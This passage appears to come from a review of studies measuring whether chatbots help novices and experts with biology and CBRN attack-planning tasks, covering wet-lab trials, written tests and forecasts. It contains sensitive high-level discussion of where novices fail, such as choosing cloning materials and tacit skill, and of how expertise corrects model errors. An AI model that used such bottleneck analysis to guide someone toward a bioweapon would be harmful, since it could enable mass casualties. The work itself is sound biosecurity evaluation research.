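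The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the AI. One of them gave the whole task to three sub-agents, didn't look at their reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result. An expert who never looks detects no more errors than a novice, so *d* in the model depends on behaviour as well as knowledge. The novices' work was also more complete. Half of them produced a fully working analysis with example output, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts' work was somewhat more valid. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

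### Recognising an error without being able to fix it

Most experiments score only the final answer, so they don't show whether a person who got it wrong had suspected a problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* partly shows this, because physicians rated the AI's answers and made their own diagnoses before and after seeing them. When the AI's answer was misleading, they tended to rate it neutrally or negatively, yet their second diagnoses were often no better or worse than their first. Showing them the AI's reasoning didn't help.

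The physicians seem to have sensed that something was wrong without finding the right diagnosis. But some of those whose answers didn't change may simply have ignored the bad advice, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Expertise affects what a person can do after rejecting an AI's answer. In the AI-assisted exam, experts were more likely to recognise and ignore false statements, and they mostly used the assistant to sanity-check their own answers. One novice in the reverse-engineering study lost faith in the AI's search for security flaws and felt it would be better to look for them alone. That novice had enough training to try, whereas a complete beginner could only ask again or ask a different model.

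### Why professional labels predict so little

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The same researchers' later and larger meta-analysis also found this. People with AI outperformed both by about 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did about 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

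The type of participant made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the mammogram results. One explanation is that labels such as "doctor" or "crowdworker" are poor indicators of whether a person is better than a given AI system at a given task.

An experiment cited in the meta-analysis illustrates this. It included the decision task mentioned earlier, spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people were less accurate than the AI and made its results worse. People from the same pool also identified birds with an AI that was as accurate as the one used for the reviews. Alone, the people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. An evaluator would therefore learn more from measuring a person's unaided skill at each step than from asking about their degree.

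An evaluator can infer little from the average loss in these experiments about tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. The meta-analysis excluded such tasks, which matter most for an inability argument. About 85 per cent of its results also came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On tasks where people had to create something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

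### How far the results carry over to long, hazardous tasks

The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and the reverse engineers took a little over an hour per program. A person planning serious harm might have months to compare sources, repeat questions and try things out. They would also be more motivated than participants who were paid £2.25 to imagine they were ill. Both differences suggest the experiments understate how many wrong answers a determined novice could catch.

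Other differences point the opposite way. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Checking a step in hazardous work can be slow or dangerous, and an attacker can't consult a specialist without risking discovery.

Long tasks also give early errors more time to spread. Wang and colleagues concluded that the most useful controls for failed agent runs are rereading evidence the agent ignored, settling the terms of the task before work begins, and rechecking the agent's beliefs against its environment. A novice can reread a log but needs to know what a task involves to settle its terms.

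Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The physicians received wrong advice in half the cases, and people may be less alert when errors are rare. Researchers also have to choose errors that they can score fairly. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos with the help of AI scores, 26 of which the researchers had falsified. The researchers excluded errors that a person could recognise only with subject knowledge from outside the video, although expertise should help most with those.

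The exact rates are therefore less likely to carry over to other settings than the general pattern, which is that more experienced people tend to catch more wrong answers but still accept many. None of the experiments required participants to do hands-on laboratory work.

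## Laboratory trials with beginners in biology

A beginner using a chatbot in the laboratory has to supply the physical skill and catch the chatbot's errors. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners in the laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

### How the Active Site trial worked

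Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Although they were novices in the laboratory, many probably understood more of a chatbot's answers than a member of the public would.

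For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 participants worked with the internet alone and 77 with the internet plus the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An independent statistician assigned them at random. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the results. Everyone first had four hours of training in using chatbots, and nobody could ask an outsider for help.

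The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. Together they model the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to pick materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

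The trial left out some obstacles of a real project, because the organisers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and set each task as a separate exercise. Completing every task would not have shown that a participant could carry out a whole project. In other ways the trial was harder than a real project, because participants had only one four-hour session each weekday and could not study at home.

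### Few finished, but chatbot users got further

Four of the 77 participants with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result therefore cannot rule out either that chatbots cut the success rate by about three-quarters or that they more than doubled it.

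| Task | Internet alone | Internet and chatbots | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this favourable to chatbots if they made no difference. Only the gap in cell culture comes close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. Participants with chatbots also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who kept attending, the success rates were 79.7 per cent with chatbots and 62.5 per cent without (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable, because people may have dropped out for reasons related to how well they were doing.

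After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues added a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, which would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 14. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and a small reduction in success. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

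The clearest sign of help was in the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the chatbot group completed each step except the last one in cloning. They estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people get further. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success, though the trial couldn't test this.

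The trial was also too small for the success rates it observed. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8 per cent without chatbots and 40.4 per cent with them. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only 36 per cent of the time, and a tripling 73 per cent of the time. A developer could reasonably cite the trial as evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but not as evidence of no effect.

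Success was also concentrated in a few people. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. By that calculation, about 1 per cent of the internet group would have completed all three, but 6.6 per cent did. This is partly because participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus. But of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus, at least five also completed cloning, compared with 18 per cent of the whole group. Average results for beginners are therefore a poor guide to what the most capable beginners can do.

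### Errors that the beginners did not repair

Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the chatbots but struggled with cloning. Cloning required the chatbots to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong in ways a beginner would not notice. Participants with chatbots requested their first materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

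*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, which used the participants' notebooks. Of the 60 chatbot users who requested materials for cloning, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. Another 27 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and four chose the right materials but the wrong method. The original count had suggested that most users failed for lack of physical skill, because 56 of the 60 appeared to have requested the correct materials, but many of the users had requested a mixture of right and wrong ones.

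If the other 31 chatbot users had also started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 users would have completed cloning instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, since the people who chose the right materials may also have been better at the practical work. But choosing the materials took no physical skill, so a person trained in cloning could probably have corrected the choice just by reading the plan. The practical work was also a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

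Participants could get test results for their cloned products within a day, so they could find out if an attempt had failed. But a failed test doesn't show whether the plan or the handling was at fault. A beginner who blames their handling may practise more and repeat the same wrong plan. In terms of the model, they detect the failure but can't repair it because they don't know which step caused it.

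Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse. Novices may therefore have fewer weaknesses to make up for in newer chatbots, and a repeat of the trial could find more uplift, but nobody has yet shown this with people in a laboratory. The internet group completed cloning about as often as the chatbot group, so there is no clear sign that bad advice left people worse off than they would have been without a chatbot.

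Neither the amount of chatbot use, which ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at cell culture. The estimates are imprecise, so heavier use could still have helped moderately. Two in five chatbot users never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a chatbot spot a problem that the user couldn't describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users came to see the chatbots as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

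Beginners who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. General problem-solving ability may therefore matter more among beginners than how much they use a chatbot.

### How much tacit knowledge mattered

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices do much better with chatbots on tasks that involve no laboratory work. Tacit knowledge is a common explanation for the difference between these results and those from the laboratory, and the Active Site trial partly supports it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, more easily from a demonstration than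 from text.

However, more than half of the internet group completed cell culture, which relies heavily on these skills. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that beginners would find cell culture difficult without a mentor. With videos, eight weeks and unlimited attempts, many people learned enough by themselves to complete it.

The results for each task also differed from what the researchers expected. In simulations they ran when planning the trial, they assumed that chatbots would raise success at cloning from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent but success at cell culture only from 53 to 58 per cent. In the trial, cell culture showed the largest gain and cloning showed none. If tacit knowledge had been the main limit on what chatbots could do, they should have helped least with cell culture. They may have helped more with it than with cloning because general instructions for cell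 culture are widely available and mostly right, whereas the cloning task required a correct answer about particular sequences. But participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, so the trial can't cleanly separate the effect of chatbots on one task from their effect on another.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows in more detail how novices handle a chatbot's mistakes (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five to use the internet alone. Each participant tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a routine task that takes three days, and those who failed could try again.

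| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

After two attempts, the groups differed by one person, which could easily be chance. Laboratory staff also helped participants who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, so participants would probably have succeeded less often on their own.

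One person in each group passed every check on the third day, but the final test found no protein, so physical work can also fail without intermediate checks showing it.

An earlier version of the study used a form of ChatGPT with video and voice, which often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Beginners could see that the button was missing but might not know what to press instead. The instruction caused confusion, and switching to ChatGPT o1 seemed to solve the problem, but participants then complained that its long, detailed answers slowed the work down. Volunteers had also found the video and voice version distracting and mostly relied on its text, so a chatbot with video isn't necessarily as useful as a good demonstration on YouTube.

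Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and letting participants attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. They also suggest adding obstacles such as mislabelled samples. A larger study designed this way could estimate how often people detect and repair errors.

### Why beginners can't stand in for experts

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts could have used the same chatbots better. An expert can judge an answer, discard the parts that are wrong and ask a precise follow-up question, while a novice may not know that anything is missing. They give this as one reason their results look weaker than both the models' benchmark scores and reports of AI helping trained scientists. This explanation also fits the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions far more often than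 the others.

The trial can't test this explanation because it had no experts. Researchers would need at least four groups, with novices and experts each working with and without chatbots. Otherwise they can't tell whether experts gain more from a chatbot or are already better at the task.

A trial with experts would also need harder tasks. If experts already completed 80 per cent of the current tasks without AI, for example, a chatbot could raise their success rate by a factor of at most 1.25, however many of its errors they corrected.

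Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots helped participants with more biology experience more or less than others, and found no significant difference (P = 0.27). This is weak evidence about experts, because participants averaged fewer than 5 points out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience and about 0.5 out of 6 on the questions about cell culture. The test therefore compared people with almost no experience with people who had slightly more. Experience did not clearly predict success in the internet group either, which suggests that the differences in experience were too small to matter.

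The check covered only cell culture, because too few people completed the harder tasks. It therefore left out cloning, where the chatbots made most of their damaging errors and expertise would probably have helped most. The result was also imprecise. The chatbots' estimated effect on the odds of success fell by about a third for each extra standard deviation of experience, but the interval runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of a third. By this reference's own estimate, based on the width of that interval, the effect would have had to change by a factor of roughly 2.7 per standard deviation for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

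### What experts thought beginners could do

Asking experts to predict how novices will perform is cheaper than running a trial, but the predictions for this trial were too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

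| Success at all three core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virology experts' forecasts were furthest from the result in both groups. They mainly overestimated what beginners can do, even without AI, which is an error on the side of caution. Their two medians imply that chatbots would multiply success by about 1.3, close to the trial's own pooled estimate for the core tasks, while the medians for all forecasters imply a factor of more than 2. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, people who have practised a technique for years may forget how hard it was to learn, and developers often rely on such people to judge what a novice could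 manage.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Respondents expected modest progress if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of chatbot users would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

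According to a post for METR by one of its organisers, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which AI companies launched four new frontier models. A developer who has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it can't wait for such a trial. The organiser proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls, but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The organiser also urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

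The same post warns that a trial's results depend on both the model's capability and the participants' ability to use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the chatbots well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The results could therefore understate what a practised user would achieve with the same model.

### Trained users, agents and newer models

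No laboratory trial published between February and early November 2026 appears to have used trained participants, AI agents or newer models to compare people's performance with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on the Active Site trial for its evidence on laboratory tasks. More recent work addresses parts of the question but does not measure uplift in the laboratory.

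Trained people get results with AI when they also have a well-equipped laboratory. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that made a test protein for 40 per cent less than the previous record. Scientists chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 designed the details of the experiments, and a robotic laboratory carried them out. A novice working with a chatbot would lack both the scientists' judgement and the robots' physical skill. It's unclear how much GPT-5 contributed, because there was no comparison team without it and the largest improvement came when the scientists gave it new tools and upgraded their materials at the same time.

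The latest agents are still poor at choosing the next experiment, a weakness that a user's expertise could probably make up for. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An expert might supply such a hint in seconds, whereas a novice wouldn't know what to say. Reilly and colleagues, who work at a company that develops such tests, ran each agent only once per task and never with a human partner.

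OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) also tests agents without people, on 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes how ten trained biologists directed an AI agent and checked its work on their own data, but the work was computer analysis and there was no group without AI.

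Trained scientists may also gain less from AI in the laboratory than at a desk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work.

The METR post explains why trials with experts are slow to appear. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Research that could also help an attacker needs closer oversight. The post calls on researchers to start piloting designs for such trials now.

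## Written and computer-based trials in biology and related fields

Written trials involve no laboratory work, so participants need knowledge but no physical skill. They therefore test more directly whether people can find and correct a model's mistakes. They also cost less than laboratory trials, and developers have run several with PhD biologists. But nobody tries the answers in a laboratory, so researchers have to mark them against an answer key or ask experts whether they would work.

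### What models add to a novice's answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did one coding or design task each, either with models or without.

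The eight task sets had time limits ranging from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Participants with AI access could choose among several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. The participants were novices in biology, but not all were novices with AI, since some had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts.

After statistical adjustment, participants were right about 5 per cent of the time without models and just over 17 per cent of the time with them, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes the group with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The scores are low partly because many questions asked for every correct statement in a list, so one mistake made the whole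 answer wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure for a different task. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol in virology. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. The ratio implies that using a model would raise the success rate to 34 per cent if 10 per cent of people succeed without one, or to 82 per cent if half do.

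The SecureBio and Scale AI researchers also had expert scores for four of the test sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent for novices with models.

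The experts had no AI, so their scores don't measure how many of a model's errors an expert would make up for. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison still suggests that a model and more time can substitute for years of training on questions like these. An expert with the same models and the same 90 minutes might have done much better than either group, or might have discarded correct answers, as the novices seem to have done.

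### How novices lost correct answers

On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with models.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

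The formula for a single step gives a rough idea of how many correct answers the novices lost. If they started from the best model's answers and never corrected a wrong one, they must have overridden 49 per cent of the correct answers to end up at 25.3 per cent in molecular biology, and 30 per cent on LAB-Bench. If they also corrected some wrong answers, they overrode even more of the correct ones. In the five-step example, a novice who overrode more than about 6 per cent of the correct ones did more harm than good.

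Overriding probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Participants often used models other than the best one, and some may have typed in only part of the question. Either would mean they never saw the correct answer.

Still, many participants did more than copy the models' answers. The researchers used an AI model to classify what participants wrote about their work. It found that 83.1 per cent of those with access to models had tried to verify an answer at least once, and 51.9 per cent had expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The researchers also report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This fits the idea of harmful overriding, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to defer, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

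The novices' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. When participants said they were 100 per cent confident, those with models scored about 45 per cent on average and those without scored about 35 per cent. Models therefore made people's confidence somewhat more accurate, but also led them to claim very high confidence much more often.

Users lose more accuracy by overriding newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, scored 57.4 per cent by itself on SecureBio's virology test, about twice what the novices scored with 2025 models. A novice who copied its answers would easily beat one who tried to improve them, at least when someone else had already written the question.

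Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table where the novices clearly beat the best model. If they never overrode a correct answer, they corrected between 8 and 9 per cent of that model's errors, close to the 9 per cent assumed for the novice in the five-step example. But the gain may have come more from their tools than from their judgement. The participants could search the web and request long research reports, whereas the models alone had to answer from a single prompt. The test also had only 18 questions, and a few participants found questions from this exam online.

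Models made no clear difference to one task, a long virology exercise. Novices scored 58.2 per cent with the internet alone and 53.4 per cent with models. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this made the task mainly about reading rather than searching for information. Much of the novices' gain on other tasks may therefore have come from help in finding the right source. Someone with training in the field would often already know where to look, so a model that mainly finds sources would help them less. But the exercise is weak evidence for this, because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version they gave to people.

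### Creating a plan and revising one

Someone who wants to cause harm needs a whole plan, and a plan can fail even if most of its parts are right. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of complete plans. Participants played an attacker in one of the four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and wrote a plan for a fixed scenario. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participant teams, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531.

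Amazon set limits on participants' education in each field. In biology, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but could not have completed a major or minor in the life sciences. The nuclear scenario had no minimum and allowed up to two courses in nuclear science. Most biology participants therefore knew more than complete beginners but less than the intermediate practitioners this reference describes.

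About a third of the teams wrote a plan in a six-hour session with the internet alone, and another third did so with an unreleased Amazon model. The rest wrote a plan with the internet alone and then spent four hours on a second day revising it with the model. Amazon could therefore measure both how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one they already had.

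Two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or organised crime graded each plan, and Amazon brought in one or two more when they disagreed widely. The graders didn't know which teams had used the model, and staff removed phrases that would have revealed it.

Gupta and colleagues call an uplift material only if, on at least one measure, creating and revising each show a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale. By this test, the biological, chemical and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The radiological plans did, so Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

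A model that fails this test can still help. The model improved the practical, non-scientific parts of existing chemical plans, but not the science. In at least one field, there were significant changes in opposite directions for creating plans and revising them.

A person's own knowledge may help explain why the two differ. Somebody who already has a plan can compare the model's suggestions with it, which makes some bad suggestions easier to reject, but revising the plan can also spoil parts that were right. Somebody who starts without a plan has less to spoil and is more likely to accept the model's framing of the problem. The study can't confirm this explanation because no team spent a second day revising its plan without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the four extra hours of work.

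Good instruction from the model did not guarantee uplift. Graders judged the instruction to be at expert level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical plans, 68 per cent of the radiological plans and 19 per cent of the biological plans. Although the chemical and radiological ratings were nearly identical, only the radiological plans showed material uplift of those two groups.

The graders differed in how convincing they found the biology plans. Technical experts gave plans written or revised with the model an average 7 per cent chance of working as intended, while experts on terrorism and crime gave the same plans 25 per cent. Both groups rated the whole plan, so the terrorism and crime experts may have missed scientific errors that the technical experts could see. If so, even experienced professionals can lack the expertise to judge a plan's weakest part.

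Amazon deliberately left out people with more training, so its results don't show how many of the remaining errors a biologist could have corrected.

### What trained biologists corrected

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial that is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written tasks, and experts who didn't know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

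| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Students | PhD biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect any but very large effects. If the figures are right, the biologists gained at least twice as much as the students, whereas in the five-step example the expert gained least. The biologists may have gained more because they can ask better questions and correct more of the answers. OpenAI chose to test with people partly because people can adapt their prompts, correct a model's mistakes and follow up.

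However, the two groups used different models. Only the biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. Style may explain part of the gains in completeness, because language models write long answers and people don't always write down everything they find.

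Other trials from the same period also found little uplift. According to Gupta and colleagues, a RAND trial published in 2024 compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant difference between those with a language model and those without (P = 0.64). An Anthropic trial with 30 experts and Claude 3 found no significant uplift. By 2025, results had begun to change. Gupta and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it in an Anthropic trial, although each group had only eight to ten members.

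Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model, contains more recent evidence on trained people. Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or biodefence 16 hours, spread over several days, to write a complete virology protocol. Many of them probably count as intermediate practitioners for this task. Graders then checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

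| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six who had only the internet. But none of their protocols was complete. The best one contained two critical failures, and all but two contained at least four.

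The agent alone did about as well as the biologists did with the same underlying model. The biologists may have corrected few of its errors, or the errors they corrected may have been roughly offset by the correct steps they overrode. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent had extra tools and ran only five times, but there is no sign that general training in biology was enough to fix the model's errors in a specialised task.

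Suppose, as a simplification, that every protocol has the same chance of failing at each of the 18 points, and that the failures are independent. With an average of 4.3 failures per protocol, fewer than 1 per cent of protocols would have none. A reviewer who repaired 30 per cent of the failures, the rate assumed for the intermediate practitioner in the five-step example, would raise that share to about 4 per cent. One who repaired 72 per cent, the rate assumed for the expert, would raise it to about 29 per cent. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many of these failures a specialist would catch, but it shows why a trial in which every protocol fails can't rule out success for a user with more knowledge.

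Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. By the same calculation, about 15 per cent of protocols would have no critical failures if the average were exactly 1.8.

In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a plan for a biological catastrophe. Expert graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed cases in which a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it in detail without questioning it. In these cases, the user framed the problem wrongly, and neither the user nor the model caught the mistake. A more knowledgeable person might not have proposed the idea.

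Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, to work through similar scenarios with the model. Most produced plans that they judged to have only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps still took considerable outside expertise. Their median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the biology specialists gave it 3, and nobody gave it 4.

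This resembles the expert in the five-step example, with high absorption but low uplift. Anthropic likewise describes the model as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". But the contrast with the other biologists may be exaggerated because the specialists rated their own plans, while independent graders rated the other biologists' plans. The specialists also had no comparison group working without the model.

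According to their comments, the model still tended to use complicated approaches where a simple one would have worked, and to elaborate on flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. It also stated speculation as confidently as established facts. A reader needs good judgement in the field to notice any of these errors. Several specialists concluded that the model helps users most in the areas they know least about, but one cautioned that people may fail to recognise errors outside their own field. If that is right, novices' reports of how much a model helped them are the least reliable.

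### From a written plan to a working one

A high score on a written test shows that a person found or recognised the right information, but not that they could carry out a plan.

Scores for the separate parts of a plan can also be misleading, because a plan can score well at every stage and still be likely to fail as a whole. Amazon told its graders to rate each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, which lets researchers see where a model helps. Amazon also asked them to rate the whole plan, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are predictions, because nobody can ethically test them.

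Graders also have to judge how much missing detail a person could fill in. Amazon gave participants only a few hours, so it told graders not to mark down a plan for being brief if they were fairly sure the team could have supplied the rest. This is reasonable for a timed test, but it makes the score depend partly on a guess about what the participants knew. A missing detail might be one that a specialist thought too obvious to write down or one that a beginner didn't know was needed.

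Unlike most others, the UK AI Security Institute had a selection of AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory. It used these tests to check a ten-point scale on which a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. The results show that a model's instructions can work, but they do not show whether the non-experts in the institute's writing trial could have followed them. The institute also found that models could retrieve the right DNA sequences but struggled to design a complete construct, for example because they joined sequences in the wrong order. A beginner would be unlikely to notice that kind of mistake.

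Anthropic notes that a large gap would remain between a perfect score in its virology trial and a successful procedure, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts. In actual laboratories, Hong and colleagues found that using models did not significantly increase the number of beginners who completed the core tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But people who were more determined or doing better may also have used the model more.

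Written trials can also underestimate what people can do. They usually grade the plan a person has at the end of the session, whereas someone working in a laboratory can see an attempt fail, look for the cause and try again. Repeated attempts would probably help specialists more, since beginners often can't tell which step caused a failure.

The comparison with people who have only the internet is also becoming harder to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that people in the comparison group can use commercial AI tools after hours, or learn about the task from participants who have AI access. Either would make the measured uplift too small. Anthropic uses the tools available in 2023 as its baseline, but the internet has changed since then. If search results now contain AI-written answers, a group with only the internet may already be getting some help from AI.

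*STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that proper incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. Most of the people who answered written questions for SecureBio and Scale AI were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep checking a doubtful answer.

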